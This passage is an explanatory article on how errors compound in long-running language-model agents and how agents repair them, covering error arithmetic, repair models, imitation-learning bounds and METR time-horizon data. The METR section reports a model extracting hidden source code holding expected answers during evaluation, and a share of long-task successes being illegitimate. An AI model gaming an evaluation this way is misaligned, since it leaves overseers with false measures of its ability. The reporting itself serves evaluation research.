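# How errors accumulate in long-running language-model agents, and how agents recover from the damage they cause

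## How an agent works through a task, and what counts as an error

A language-model agent is a program that gives a large language model a goal and some tools, and lets the model act repeatedly until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The tools may be a web browser, a spreadsheet, or commands that change a company's database. A long task can take dozens or hundreds of actions, and each one starts from the state left by earlier actions, so an early mistake can spoil later work even if the agent carries out every later step correctly. Researchers study how fast mistakes turn into failed tasks as the tasks get longer, and whether agents can find and repair the damage before the task ends.

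### The agent loop

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, describe the mechanism in its usual form. The agent starts with a goal and a first observation, such as a screenshot or the text of a web page. The model writes an action, often with some reasoning before it. Software around the model (the harness) executes the action and returns a new observation: the page that loaded, the rows a query found, an error message. One action and its observation make a step, and the full sequence of steps in one attempt at the task is the trajectory. The model then picks its next action from the goal and from what it can read of the steps so far:

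$$a_{t+1} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid g, h_t)$$

Here $g$ is the goal, $h_t$ is the history after step $t$, and $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the model uses to turn its input into a probability for each possible next action.

The history is the record of earlier steps that the harness shows the model. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), almost every agent framework builds it by appending each action exactly as the model wrote it, followed by the tool's output. A failed command therefore stays in the history, followed by its error message. Some systems shorten a long history before passing it on, so the model doesn't see the full trajectory.

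Suppose a company that runs boat trips asks an agent to move 40 customer bookings to new dates. The company supplies a list that gives a new date for every booking except 14, 22 and 31. These belong to the same party as booking 9, and the list says to use the same date as booking 9. Each sailing takes at most eight bookings, and if a sailing is full, the agent should use the next one with room. The agent works down the list. For each booking, it sends a command with the booking number and the new date, and the booking tool returns a receipt, which is a short message stating what the command did. After eight bookings, the agent's history contains eight commands and eight receipts, and the company's database contains eight changed rows.

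### History and environment state

Those rows belong to the environment state, which is everything the agent's actions have changed that persists outside the model. The model receives only what the tools return, which can be a very small part of this state. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of an agent that updates one customer record in a company's digital workspace. The agent gets back the updated record, or perhaps just a success message, while the state of the workspace may include millions of files, service configurations and system logs. Some actions leave hardly any trace in the history. Deleting a file, an example from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), can change the state without producing any informative output.

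Researchers commonly model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematics for acting on incomplete information. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) is one of several papers to do so. The part that matters here fits in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{T}(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent chooses its action $a_t$ from the history $h_t$. The environment then moves from its actual state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, regardless of what the history contains. The agent learns about this change only through the observation. If the observation leaves something out, or the model misreads it, the history no longer matches the environment's actual state, but the agent still uses the history to choose its actions.

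*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls the history the record and the environment state the world, and observes that nothing ensures that the record describes the world correctly. It reports how often this goes wrong on AgentCE-Bench, a test in which the agent fills a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right value for each square and committing it. The agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs. In 393 of those (37%), the environment held a wrong value that the agent's own receipt had confirmed as set. The receipts correctly showed that the tool had stored the value the agent sent, but the agent had sent the wrong value.

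On AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications backed by a database, the same researchers found that all 72 successful writes had taken effect, so they had to create mismatches between receipts and the database themselves. Across these two tests, the problem that arose without their intervention was accurate receipts for wrong actions, not false receipts. Real tools may be less reliable, since live services time out and return stale data in ways that a simulation need not. Pakhomov and colleagues also caution that their experiments do not estimate how often an agent's history differs from its environment in actual use.

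### The slip at booking 9

The boat company's list gives 12 June as the new date for booking 9. The agent sends 21 June instead. The tool stores 21 June and returns "Booking 9 updated".

The history now contains the right date (in the company's list), the wrong date (in the agent's own command) and a success message. Nothing in it marks the command as a mistake. At booking 14, the agent needs the date of booking 9 and copies 21 June from its earlier command. It does the same at bookings 22 and 31. Then it reaches booking 36, which does belong on 21 June. That sailing already has eight bookings, four that belong there and four from the misplaced party, so the tool rejects the change. The agent follows the company's rule and puts booking 36 on the next sailing with room, on 22 June.

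| Booking | Correct date | What the history shows | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 June | Command with 21 June, then "updated" | 21 June |
| 14, 22, 31 | 12 June, same as booking 9 | Commands with 21 June, each followed by "updated" | 21 June |
| 36 | 21 June | 21 June refused as full, then a command with 22 June and "updated" | 22 June |
| The other 35 | As listed | Correct commands, each followed by "updated" | Correct dates |

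One slip produced five wrong bookings, but the agent misread its instructions only when making the first. From booking 10 onwards, it did what the list and the rules required, given the information it had. Booking 36 went wrong because the misplaced party had taken up the room, although the booking itself did not have the wrong date.

The history and the database agree on every row, so an agent that compares the two will find nothing wrong, but both conflict with the company's list. A state inconsistency is an environment state that breaks the task's own rules, as this one does, or differs from what the history shows. The second kind would also be present here if the harness had replaced the old commands with a summary reading "bookings 1 to 9 moved as listed".

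### Error and failure

Engineers who build fault-tolerant computers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from the correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the presumed cause of an error.

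By these definitions, the row for booking 9 is an error from the moment the tool stores it, but the failure comes only when the company takes back its bookings with wrong dates in them. Many errors never cause a failure, because the system never uses the part of the state that contains them or because something overwrites it first. A second pass down the company's list, for example, would overwrite 21 June with 12 June. Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish detected errors, which a message or signal has revealed, from latent ones, which nothing has revealed. The error in booking 9 stays latent throughout, since the refusal at booking 36 indicated a full boat rather than a wrong date.

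The time between an error and a failure depends on where we draw the boundary of the system. If the booking tool e-mails each customer as soon as a date changes, the customer for booking 9 has the wrong date within seconds. For that customer, the service has already failed while the agent is still working on booking 10.

*My FAULT* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a real run in which an agent made several errors but still completed its task. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it on a side table. Three times it tried to heat the tomato at the wrong moment and got back "Nothing happens." Later it assumed that the tomato was hot, but examined it at step 15 and found that it was cold. It then heated the tomato properly and delivered it, finishing in 19 steps. Another run in the same group, without such errors, took eight steps, so the errors made the task take longer.

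The agent recovered in the tomato run because an observation contradicted its assumption. The same sort of check would not catch the error in booking 9, because a database query would return 21 June, the date already in the agent's command. To catch that error, the agent has to go back to the company's list. The agent also had nothing to undo in the tomato run, because the tomato had been cold all along.

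The distinction between fault and error matters for repair. *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) explains it with a database. Repairing the fault may mean replacing the program that wrote bad data, while repairing the error means changing the data. Most systems need to repair the error to carry on. Repairing the fault is very desirable but not always essential. An agent can correct the five bookings without anyone finding out why the model swapped two digits.

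Papers on agents use "error" more loosely. Duan and colleagues adopt the definition of an error as an incorrect state, but the errors they list include misread requirements, incorrect tool calls and repeated actions that stall progress. This looser usage is partly justified, because a wrong command becomes part of the agent's history, and so part of the state from which the next step starts.

### Whose error it is

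Studies of recovery differ in where the agent's errors come from. A self-caused error is made by the same agent that must continue from it, like the agent that wrote 21 June and went on to booking 10. An injected error is one that researchers place in the history or the environment, for example by changing row 9 by hand. An inherited error is left by a different agent, as it would be if a second model took over the company's list at booking 10.

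When researchers inject an error, they know where it is and what the correct value would be, and they can test many models on exactly the same error. Fault injection is an established way to test conventional fault-tolerant systems for much the same reasons. But the errors researchers choose may not resemble any the agent would have made itself.

Self-caused errors avoid that drawback but introduce a statistical problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) points out that any error left in a model's finished output is one the model did not correct within that output, so its correction rate there on such errors is necessarily zero. Measuring how often a model catches its mistakes therefore requires logging errors as they arise, including those the agent went on to repair, as Duan and colleagues did for ReInBench, their dataset of annotated agent errors.

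A model may be more likely to reject an error that appears to come from outside its own reasoning. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's reasoning and asked the model to audit its work. In other conditions, they also repeated the claim, byte for byte, as a user message, a tool response or an entry in stored memory. In 10 of 12 pairings of model and subject, at least one of these outside labels made the model significantly more likely to name the claim and reject it. Because the researchers planted the claim in every condition, the experiment isolates the effect of the label but doesn't show how models treat their own mistakes. It also counted only explicit rejections, and the models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim.

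One paper can mix natural and injected errors, and test agents on both their own work and work they inherit. In Pakhomov and colleagues' AgentCE-Bench experiment, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna made the errors naturally, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over. On AppWorld, the researchers injected the mismatch into trajectories that GPT-5.5 had produced. GPT-5.5 then continued its own work, while seven other models continued another model's work. Pakhomov and colleagues cite one study in which changing the model made no difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but a recovery rate after a handover still does not measure how well an agent repairs damage it caused itself.

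### The three parts of recovery

Recovery means removing an error's effect so that the task can again be completed. The task may still fail, since an agent could fix booking 9 and then ruin booking 38. Deliberate recovery consists of noticing the error, finding its effects, and undoing or working around them.

Duan and colleagues trace an error and the recovery from it in a flight search. At step 3 the agent clicks on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it types "SEA" there. At step 5 it recognizes the problem. At step 8 it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search, which works around the error more than it reverses it. Some errors end without the agent recognizing them. In another example from Duan and colleagues, an agent already knows which of two products fits the budget but keeps switching between their pages to no purpose, and then simply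 selects the right one.

Locating the effects, which Randell and colleagues call damage assessment, is in their words usually "a rather uncertain and incomplete affair". One method they discuss is to treat everything since some safe point as suspect. For the boat company, that means the 31 bookings after booking 9, of which 27 are correct. The other is to inspect the state, which works only as far as someone has kept records of where information flowed or can run meaningful consistency checks. An agent that searches the database for bookings on 21 June will find eight, four of them correct, and will miss booking 36.

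For the last part, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, lists three forms. Rollback returns the system to a state saved earlier. Compensation uses redundant information in the damaged state to remove the error. Rollforward takes the system to a new state without detected errors. Rolling the database back to just before booking 9 removes all five wrong dates, but also 27 correct ones. Compensation is possible because the company's list still contains 12 June, so the agent can rewrite only the five wrong rows. To do this, it must find all five and correct them in a workable order, because booking 36 will not fit on 21 June until at least one member of the party has been moved off that date. If the 12 June sailing has since filled up, the agent can only roll forward, which here means finding a third date that the party will accept. None of the three methods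 can recall an e-mail that has already been sent.

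## The arithmetic of compounding errors, with and without repair

Suppose the boat company's agent handles each booking correctly 99 times in 100. Its chance of completing all 40 bookings without an error is 0.99^40, or about 67%. For 100 bookings, the chance falls to about 37%. This calculation leaves out repair, and even a modest amount of repair changes the answer a great deal. Arguments about long tasks usually start from the calculation without repair, and some people have drawn sweeping conclusions from it.

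### When every error is fatal

An agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps without an error with probability

$$P(n) = p^n$$

The same formula gives the horizon length, which is the task length at which the success rate falls to a stated level $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $p = 0.99$ and $s = 0.5$, the horizon is about 69 steps, and for $p = 0.999$ it is about 693. When errors are rare, $\ln p$ is almost exactly minus the error rate, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors has a horizon about ten times as long.

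| Chance of getting a step right | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 80% success | Horizon at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps | under 1 step |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps | 10 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps | 100 steps |

The last column matters to anyone who needs better than even odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 693 steps can complete only about ten steps with 99% reliability.

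*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) draws an optimistic conclusion from the horizon formula. To double its 50% horizon from 64 steps to 128, a model only has to raise its step accuracy from 98.9% to 99.5%. On a test of short questions, that gain would look like diminishing returns, even though the model now makes half as many errors and can complete tasks twice as long.

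The derivation assumes that every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened before it, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error fails the task. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions, adopt them for the illustration, and drop them in their experiments.

A constant error rate is sometimes realistic. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system's error rate per move barely changed as the researchers added disks to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. However, the researchers ran the system on a random subset of moves, so their measurements leave out any effect of an agent's earlier mistakes on its later moves. The steps of an ordinary office task also vary in difficulty far more than the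 moves of a puzzle. Measuring success rates at different task lengths is the natural way to test whether one constant error rate can describe such tasks.

Independence fails if one error makes the next more likely, as in self-conditioning, where a model makes more errors because its history already contains some of its own. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for this. Let $\bar{q}$ be the error rate on a clean history, and let each earlier error add to the chance of a new one in proportion to a coefficient $c$. The chance of an error at step $t$ is then

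$$q_t \approx \bar{q} + c\sum_{j<t} q_j \approx \bar{q}\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

If $\bar{q}$ is 1% and $c$ is 0.02, the error rate climbs from 1% at the first step to about 7% at the hundredth. These values are only for illustration. The paper presents the formula as a qualitative approximation and does not fit it to data.

Self-conditioning does not change the chance of a flawless run, because it starts only after the first error. That chance depends only on the error rate at steps that follow a clean history, whereas an average over whole trajectories also includes steps taken after an error. Suppose 100 runs of 100 steps contain 100 errors, an average of 1% per step. If the errors fall at random, about 37 runs will have none, but if they all fall in the same 10 runs, 90 will have none. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats $p^n$ as only a baseline because dependence between steps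 can make the true figure much higher or lower. Self-conditioning begins to matter once an agent can repair errors, because a run can then succeed despite an earlier error.

### LeCun's argument against language models

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula to argue that language models of the current kind have no future. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability $(1-e)^n$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. LeCun (2024) wrote in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture at Harvard, that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

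LeCun knew that the argument assumed that errors are independent. He called this "a very strong assumption" in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). By September 2025, his slide at a New York University seminar included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The formula on the slide still had no term for repair.

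In the same interview, LeCun accepted that training can make $e$ small for the questions people usually ask, but he worried about the enormous number of possible prompts that resemble nothing in the training data. This objection is more serious than the argument from the exponent, because it gives a reason why the error rate might rise in unfamiliar situations, and long tasks can produce many of them.

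One reply to LeCun is that most tokens carry little risk. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) divides the $n$ tokens of an answer into $k$ key tokens, where the model faces a real decision, and the rest, which follow almost automatically:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

An answer of 1,000 tokens might contain only 20 key ones. If the model gets each key token wrong 1% of the time and each other token wrong once in 100,000, the whole answer is correct about 81% of the time. With a uniform error rate of 1%, it would be correct about 0.004% of the time. A uniform rate therefore greatly overstates the problem when errors are concentrated in key tokens. But if a task twice as long has twice as many key decisions, the success rate still falls exponentially with length, only more slowly.

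The distinction between tokens and steps also matters when we apply LeCun's argument to agents, because a step may take a few hundred tokens. An agent that writes 200 tokens per step and gets 99% of its steps right has an error rate per token, in LeCun's sense, of about 0.005%. If that rate were 1%, the agent would get only 13% of its steps right. A calculation for a 100-step task should therefore use the error rate per step when it raises the chance of success to the power of 100. Using a plausible-looking error rate per token instead gives far too bleak a result.

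Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions the assumption that errors are never repaired. Miranda proposes measuring success at several lengths and checking which fits better, LeCun's formula or a model in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of getting back on course. The proposal concerns systems that pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the program that verifies proofs in the Lean language, so that the model can discard a bad step and try again. If the model with repair fits better, Miranda writes, LeCun's argument is "false as a model of the system we actually run". The answer could differ from one system to another. Among agents, there is already at least one counterexample to the assumption of no repair: the flight-search agent that Duan and colleagues observed typed into the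 wrong field and then resumed its search.

### Adding repair

The simplest model with repair has two states. The agent's work is either clean or contains an error. At each step, clean work acquires an error with probability $e$, and the agent repairs faulty work with probability $r$. If $g_t$ is the chance that the work is clean after $t$ steps, then

$$g_{t+1} = (1-e)\,g_t + r\,(1-g_t)$$

An agent that starts with clean work therefore has, after $n$ steps,

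$$g_n = \frac{r}{r+e} + \frac{e}{r+e}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term shrinks toward zero, leaving $r/(r+e)$ as the long-run share of time in the clean state. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.2$, that share is $0.2/0.21$, or about 95%. If the task succeeds whenever the work is clean at the end, the chance of success after 100 steps is 37% without repair and 95% with it. After 1,000 steps, the chance is still 95% with repair, but without it the chance is $p^n$, or about 4 in 100,000.

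The exponential decay disappears because old errors no longer accumulate. At a repair rate of 0.2, an error lasts five steps on average, so almost all of the remaining 5% failure rate comes from mistakes made shortly before the end. If the agent then spent ten more steps only checking for errors, with the same repair rate and no new mistakes, the failure rate would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%.

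The result depends on $r$, though, and 0.2 is just an example. With $r = 0.02$, success after 100 steps is only 68%. An agent must notice an error before it can deliberately repair it, so $r$ would be close to zero for a slip as well hidden as the one at booking 9.

The model also overestimates recovery because it ignores how long ago an error was made. It gives an error made 50 steps ago the same chance of repair as one made just now, even though the slip at booking 9 had spread to four more bookings by the end of the list. Research on why agents miss their own errors, and on how often they repair them, tests whether a constant $r$ is reasonable. Self-conditioning is a further difficulty, since errors in the history may make the agent's next action less reliable just when it needs to repair them.

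### Errors that nobody can undo

Now suppose that one error in ten is irreversible, such as sending an e-mail by mistake or deleting a file that has no backup. Each of the other nine still has a 20% chance of repair at each step. As before, faulty work acquires no new errors until it is repaired.

| Chance that the work is clean | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
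| No repair | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Every error repairable | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| One error in ten irreversible | 95% | 87% | 37% |

At ten steps, irreversible errors hardly affect the success rate. By 1,000 steps, they cause most of the failures, and the success rate is 37%, the same as an agent without repair reaches after 100 steps. Success again decays exponentially, but about a tenth as fast as without repair, because each step of clean work has a 0.1% chance of an irreversible error instead of a 1% chance of a fatal one. The 50% horizon is about 680 steps, compared with 69 without repair.

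Better repair barely helps at this point. If the agent fixed every repairable error on the next step, success after 1,000 steps would still be 37%. Halving the share of irreversible errors, from one in ten to one in twenty, would raise it to 59%. For very long tasks, preventing irreversible actions or making them reversible therefore helps more than repairing ordinary mistakes faster.

That conclusion holds for errors that are irreversible from the moment they occur. Others start out repairable and become permanent later. If the boat company's system e-mails customers at midnight, the agent has until midnight to fix booking 9. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* has a three-state model for this pattern, in which an error first contaminates the work, and the contamination then turns into failure with some probability $b$ at each step unless the agent recovers. If recovery and failure can't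 happen on the same step, an error ends in failure with probability

$$\frac{b}{b+r}$$

With $b = 0.05$, the value the paper uses for illustration, and $r = 0.05$, half of all errors end in failure. The share falls to one fifth of errors when $r$ is 0.2 and one tenth when $r$ is 0.45. Fast repair protects the agent in this model, and the paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. The two models differ on the value of fast repair because they describe different kinds of damage. Most real tasks probably contain both kinds, in proportions that depend on what the agent's tools can do. Research on errors that persist in the environment is relevant to how much of the damage is irreversible.

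### Learners that drift away from their training data

So far the error rate has been taken as given. Imitation learning, which trains a model to act by copying an expert, offers one explanation of why the rate can jump after a mistake. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, researchers collect demonstrations and train the model to choose the expert's action in every situation the expert met. But once the model acts for itself, its own actions determine which situations it meets. A model that learned to steer from a good driver may have seen only the middle of the road. A small steering error takes it near the verge, where it has no examples to follow, so it is likely to err again.

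Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let $\epsilon$ be the model's chance of disagreeing with the expert in situations the expert visits, and suppose each step of a $T$-step task can cost at most 1. The model's total cost may then exceed the expert's by as much as

$$T^2\epsilon$$

The model has about $T$ opportunities to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to $T$ remaining steps. If errors were independent, the expected number of mistakes would be only $T\epsilon$. The extra factor of $T$ arises because later errors depend on earlier ones.

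For some problems the loss does grow quadratically. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen from sequence prediction. The paper's formula corresponds to a chain in which every mistake flips all later outputs from right to wrong, until another mistake flips them back. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a sequence of 100 outputs contains 4.7 wrong ones on average, compared with 0.1 if errors were independent. A sequence of 200 contains 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong outputs. The quadratic bound is still a worst case, and a learner that returns to familiar situations after a mistake will do much better.

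The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger, is to train the model on the situations it gets itself into. The model first learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then performs the task, and the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The researchers add these answers to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat. By the later rounds, the data for a driving model include positions near the verge together with the expert's way back to the road. The extra cost is now at most about

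$$uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

The improvement from $T^2$ to $T$ therefore depends on three conditions. First, an expert must be available to label the situations the model gets into, for a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$. Second, the model must be capable of a low error rate in those situations, because DAgger guarantees only that it will do about as well as the best model of its type could on the data collected. Third, the damage must be repairable. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task even with an expert in charge, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic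 again, so irreversible errors remove the benefit here as they do in the model with repair.

### What Foster, Block and Misra changed

For more than a decade, researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to think that copying demonstrations is inherently worse than training on situations the learner itself reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that much of the apparent gap came from how earlier work trained the model and counted its errors. The classical analysis counts the steps on which model and expert disagree. Foster, Block and Misra instead train the model with the logarithmic loss, which penalizes it more when it gave the expert's choice a lower probability. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss.

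Their proof compares whole trajectories. Until the first disagreement, the model and a deterministic expert are in the same situations, so the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whichever of them is acting. The proof can therefore measure disagreement on the expert's trajectories without a penalty for the model's drift. If the total reward for a task lies between 0 and $R$, the model loses at most $R$ times the chance of any disagreement. Training on $n$ demonstrations with the logarithmic loss keeps the total loss, with high probability, to the order of

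$$\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the model could have learned. Task length does not appear in this expression. If a task pays out a fixed maximum reward however long it is, the bound does not grow with length at all. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the bound grows in proportion to $T$, which previously seemed to require training on the learner's own situations.

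This proof assumes nothing about repair. Like $p^n$, it allows for the agent losing all of its reward after the first disagreement. Its result is better because it shows that disagreements can be rare over a whole trajectory. The older bound still holds for a model with a given error rate per step.

These conditions are hard for language-model agents to meet. The expert must be deterministic, always choosing the same action in the same situation. The set of policies must include the expert's policy exactly, and the model must use the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. If each step has separate parameters, the quadratic growth returns for tasks that give a reward at every step. It also returns for experts who vary their actions, unless the task satisfies a condition much like the one on $u$. People who write text or do office work vary their actions, so the most favourable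 version of the theorem doesn't apply to them directly.

The experiments are still encouraging. Foster and colleagues trained models to imitate experts in a simulated walking task and an Atari game. With rewards put on a common scale and the number of demonstrations held fixed, longer tasks did not increase the loss relative to the expert. Length also made little difference in simplified language-generation experiments, though they call those results more nuanced. They still think training on situations the learner itself reaches can help, for example when no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the expert. That case is probably common, and these bounds don't settle whether language-model agents benefit from training on their own mistakes, which is an empirical question.

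## How success falls with task length in agent evaluations

If an agent makes errors at a constant rate and never repairs them, its success rate falls exponentially with task length, whereas frequent repair makes it level off. In tests on tasks of many lengths, success falls more slowly than exponentially. This is weaker evidence of repair than it may seem, because long tasks also differ from short ones in other ways.

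### How METR estimates a time horizon

Much of the discussion relies on data from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do on their own. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It is a horizon length like those in the previous section, but measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

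The suite behind the figures below, Time Horizon 1.1, has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It estimates the length of the rest. The agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs, not the time the agent spends working. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

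METR fits a curve to each model's results. In an analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the formula, which we can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

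$$H_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The ratio between the two horizons therefore depends only on $\beta$. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon if $\beta$ is 1, and about a tenth if $\beta$ is 0.6.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026. The last column is the 80% horizon divided by the 50% horizon.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
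|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

These estimates are rough, especially for the strongest models. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. METR regards any measurement above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable, and only five of the tasks take people that long. The results also depend on the harness as well as the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

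Cheating has made some newer models harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer during its evaluation, among other exploits. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

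On 20 November 2026, METR published newer results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. The 80% and 50% horizons in the table predate this update.

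### Ord's constant-hazard hypothesis

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. For every minute that a person would need for the task, the agent runs the same risk of failing, however much of the task it has already completed. In other words, the hazard rate is constant. This is the formula $p^n$ with minutes of human work in place of steps, and it makes the 50% horizon a half-life:

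$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H_{50}}$$

Setting $P$ to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

$$\frac{H_{80}}{H_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

Under this hypothesis, an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours should have an 80% horizon of about 97 minutes and a 99% horizon of just over four minutes. One point on the curve determines all the others, so measuring a second point is enough to test the hypothesis.

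All six ratios in the table are below 0.32, as are two older results. On METR's earlier suite, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5, also on the earlier suite, were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. With a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

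A ratio below 0.32 means that agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would predict, given their results on long ones. One way to describe this is to let the hazard change with length. Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for modelling how long machines or patients survive. It adds one parameter, $\kappa$, to Ord's formula:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/H_{50})^{\kappa}}, \qquad \frac{H_{80}}{H_{50}} \approx 0.32^{1/\kappa}$$

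If $\kappa$ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If $\kappa$ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.17 corresponds to a $\kappa$ of about 0.63, which would make the hazard after eight hours a little less than half the hazard after one hour. This conversion is approximate because METR read the two horizons off a different curve. METR also tested how well several curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own.

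The ratio is hard to measure, though, and several of the known problems lower it. METR's formula assumes that a model almost never fails a very short task, but real models occasionally do. Those few failures flatten the whole fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR refit the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours, and the ratio rose from 0.10 to more than 0.22.

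Errors in the task lengths also flatten the curve. METR estimates that the time one person takes is within a factor of about three of the task's true length in only 80% of cases. If a one-hour task is recorded as a three-hour task, an agent that completes it seems better at long tasks than it is. Undetected cheating has a similar effect when concentrated in long tasks. According to Metavert, METR's Frontier Risk Report found that at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

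Across the curves METR tried for Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. If one method produced both of the largest corrections, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon would be about 0.3, close to Ord's prediction of 0.32. Differences between models also deserve little weight, because METR predicted the held-out results best when it gave all models the same slope, and so the same ratio. The evidence favours a ratio somewhat below 0.32, but closer to it than the raw figures suggest.

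### Mixed tasks flatten the curve

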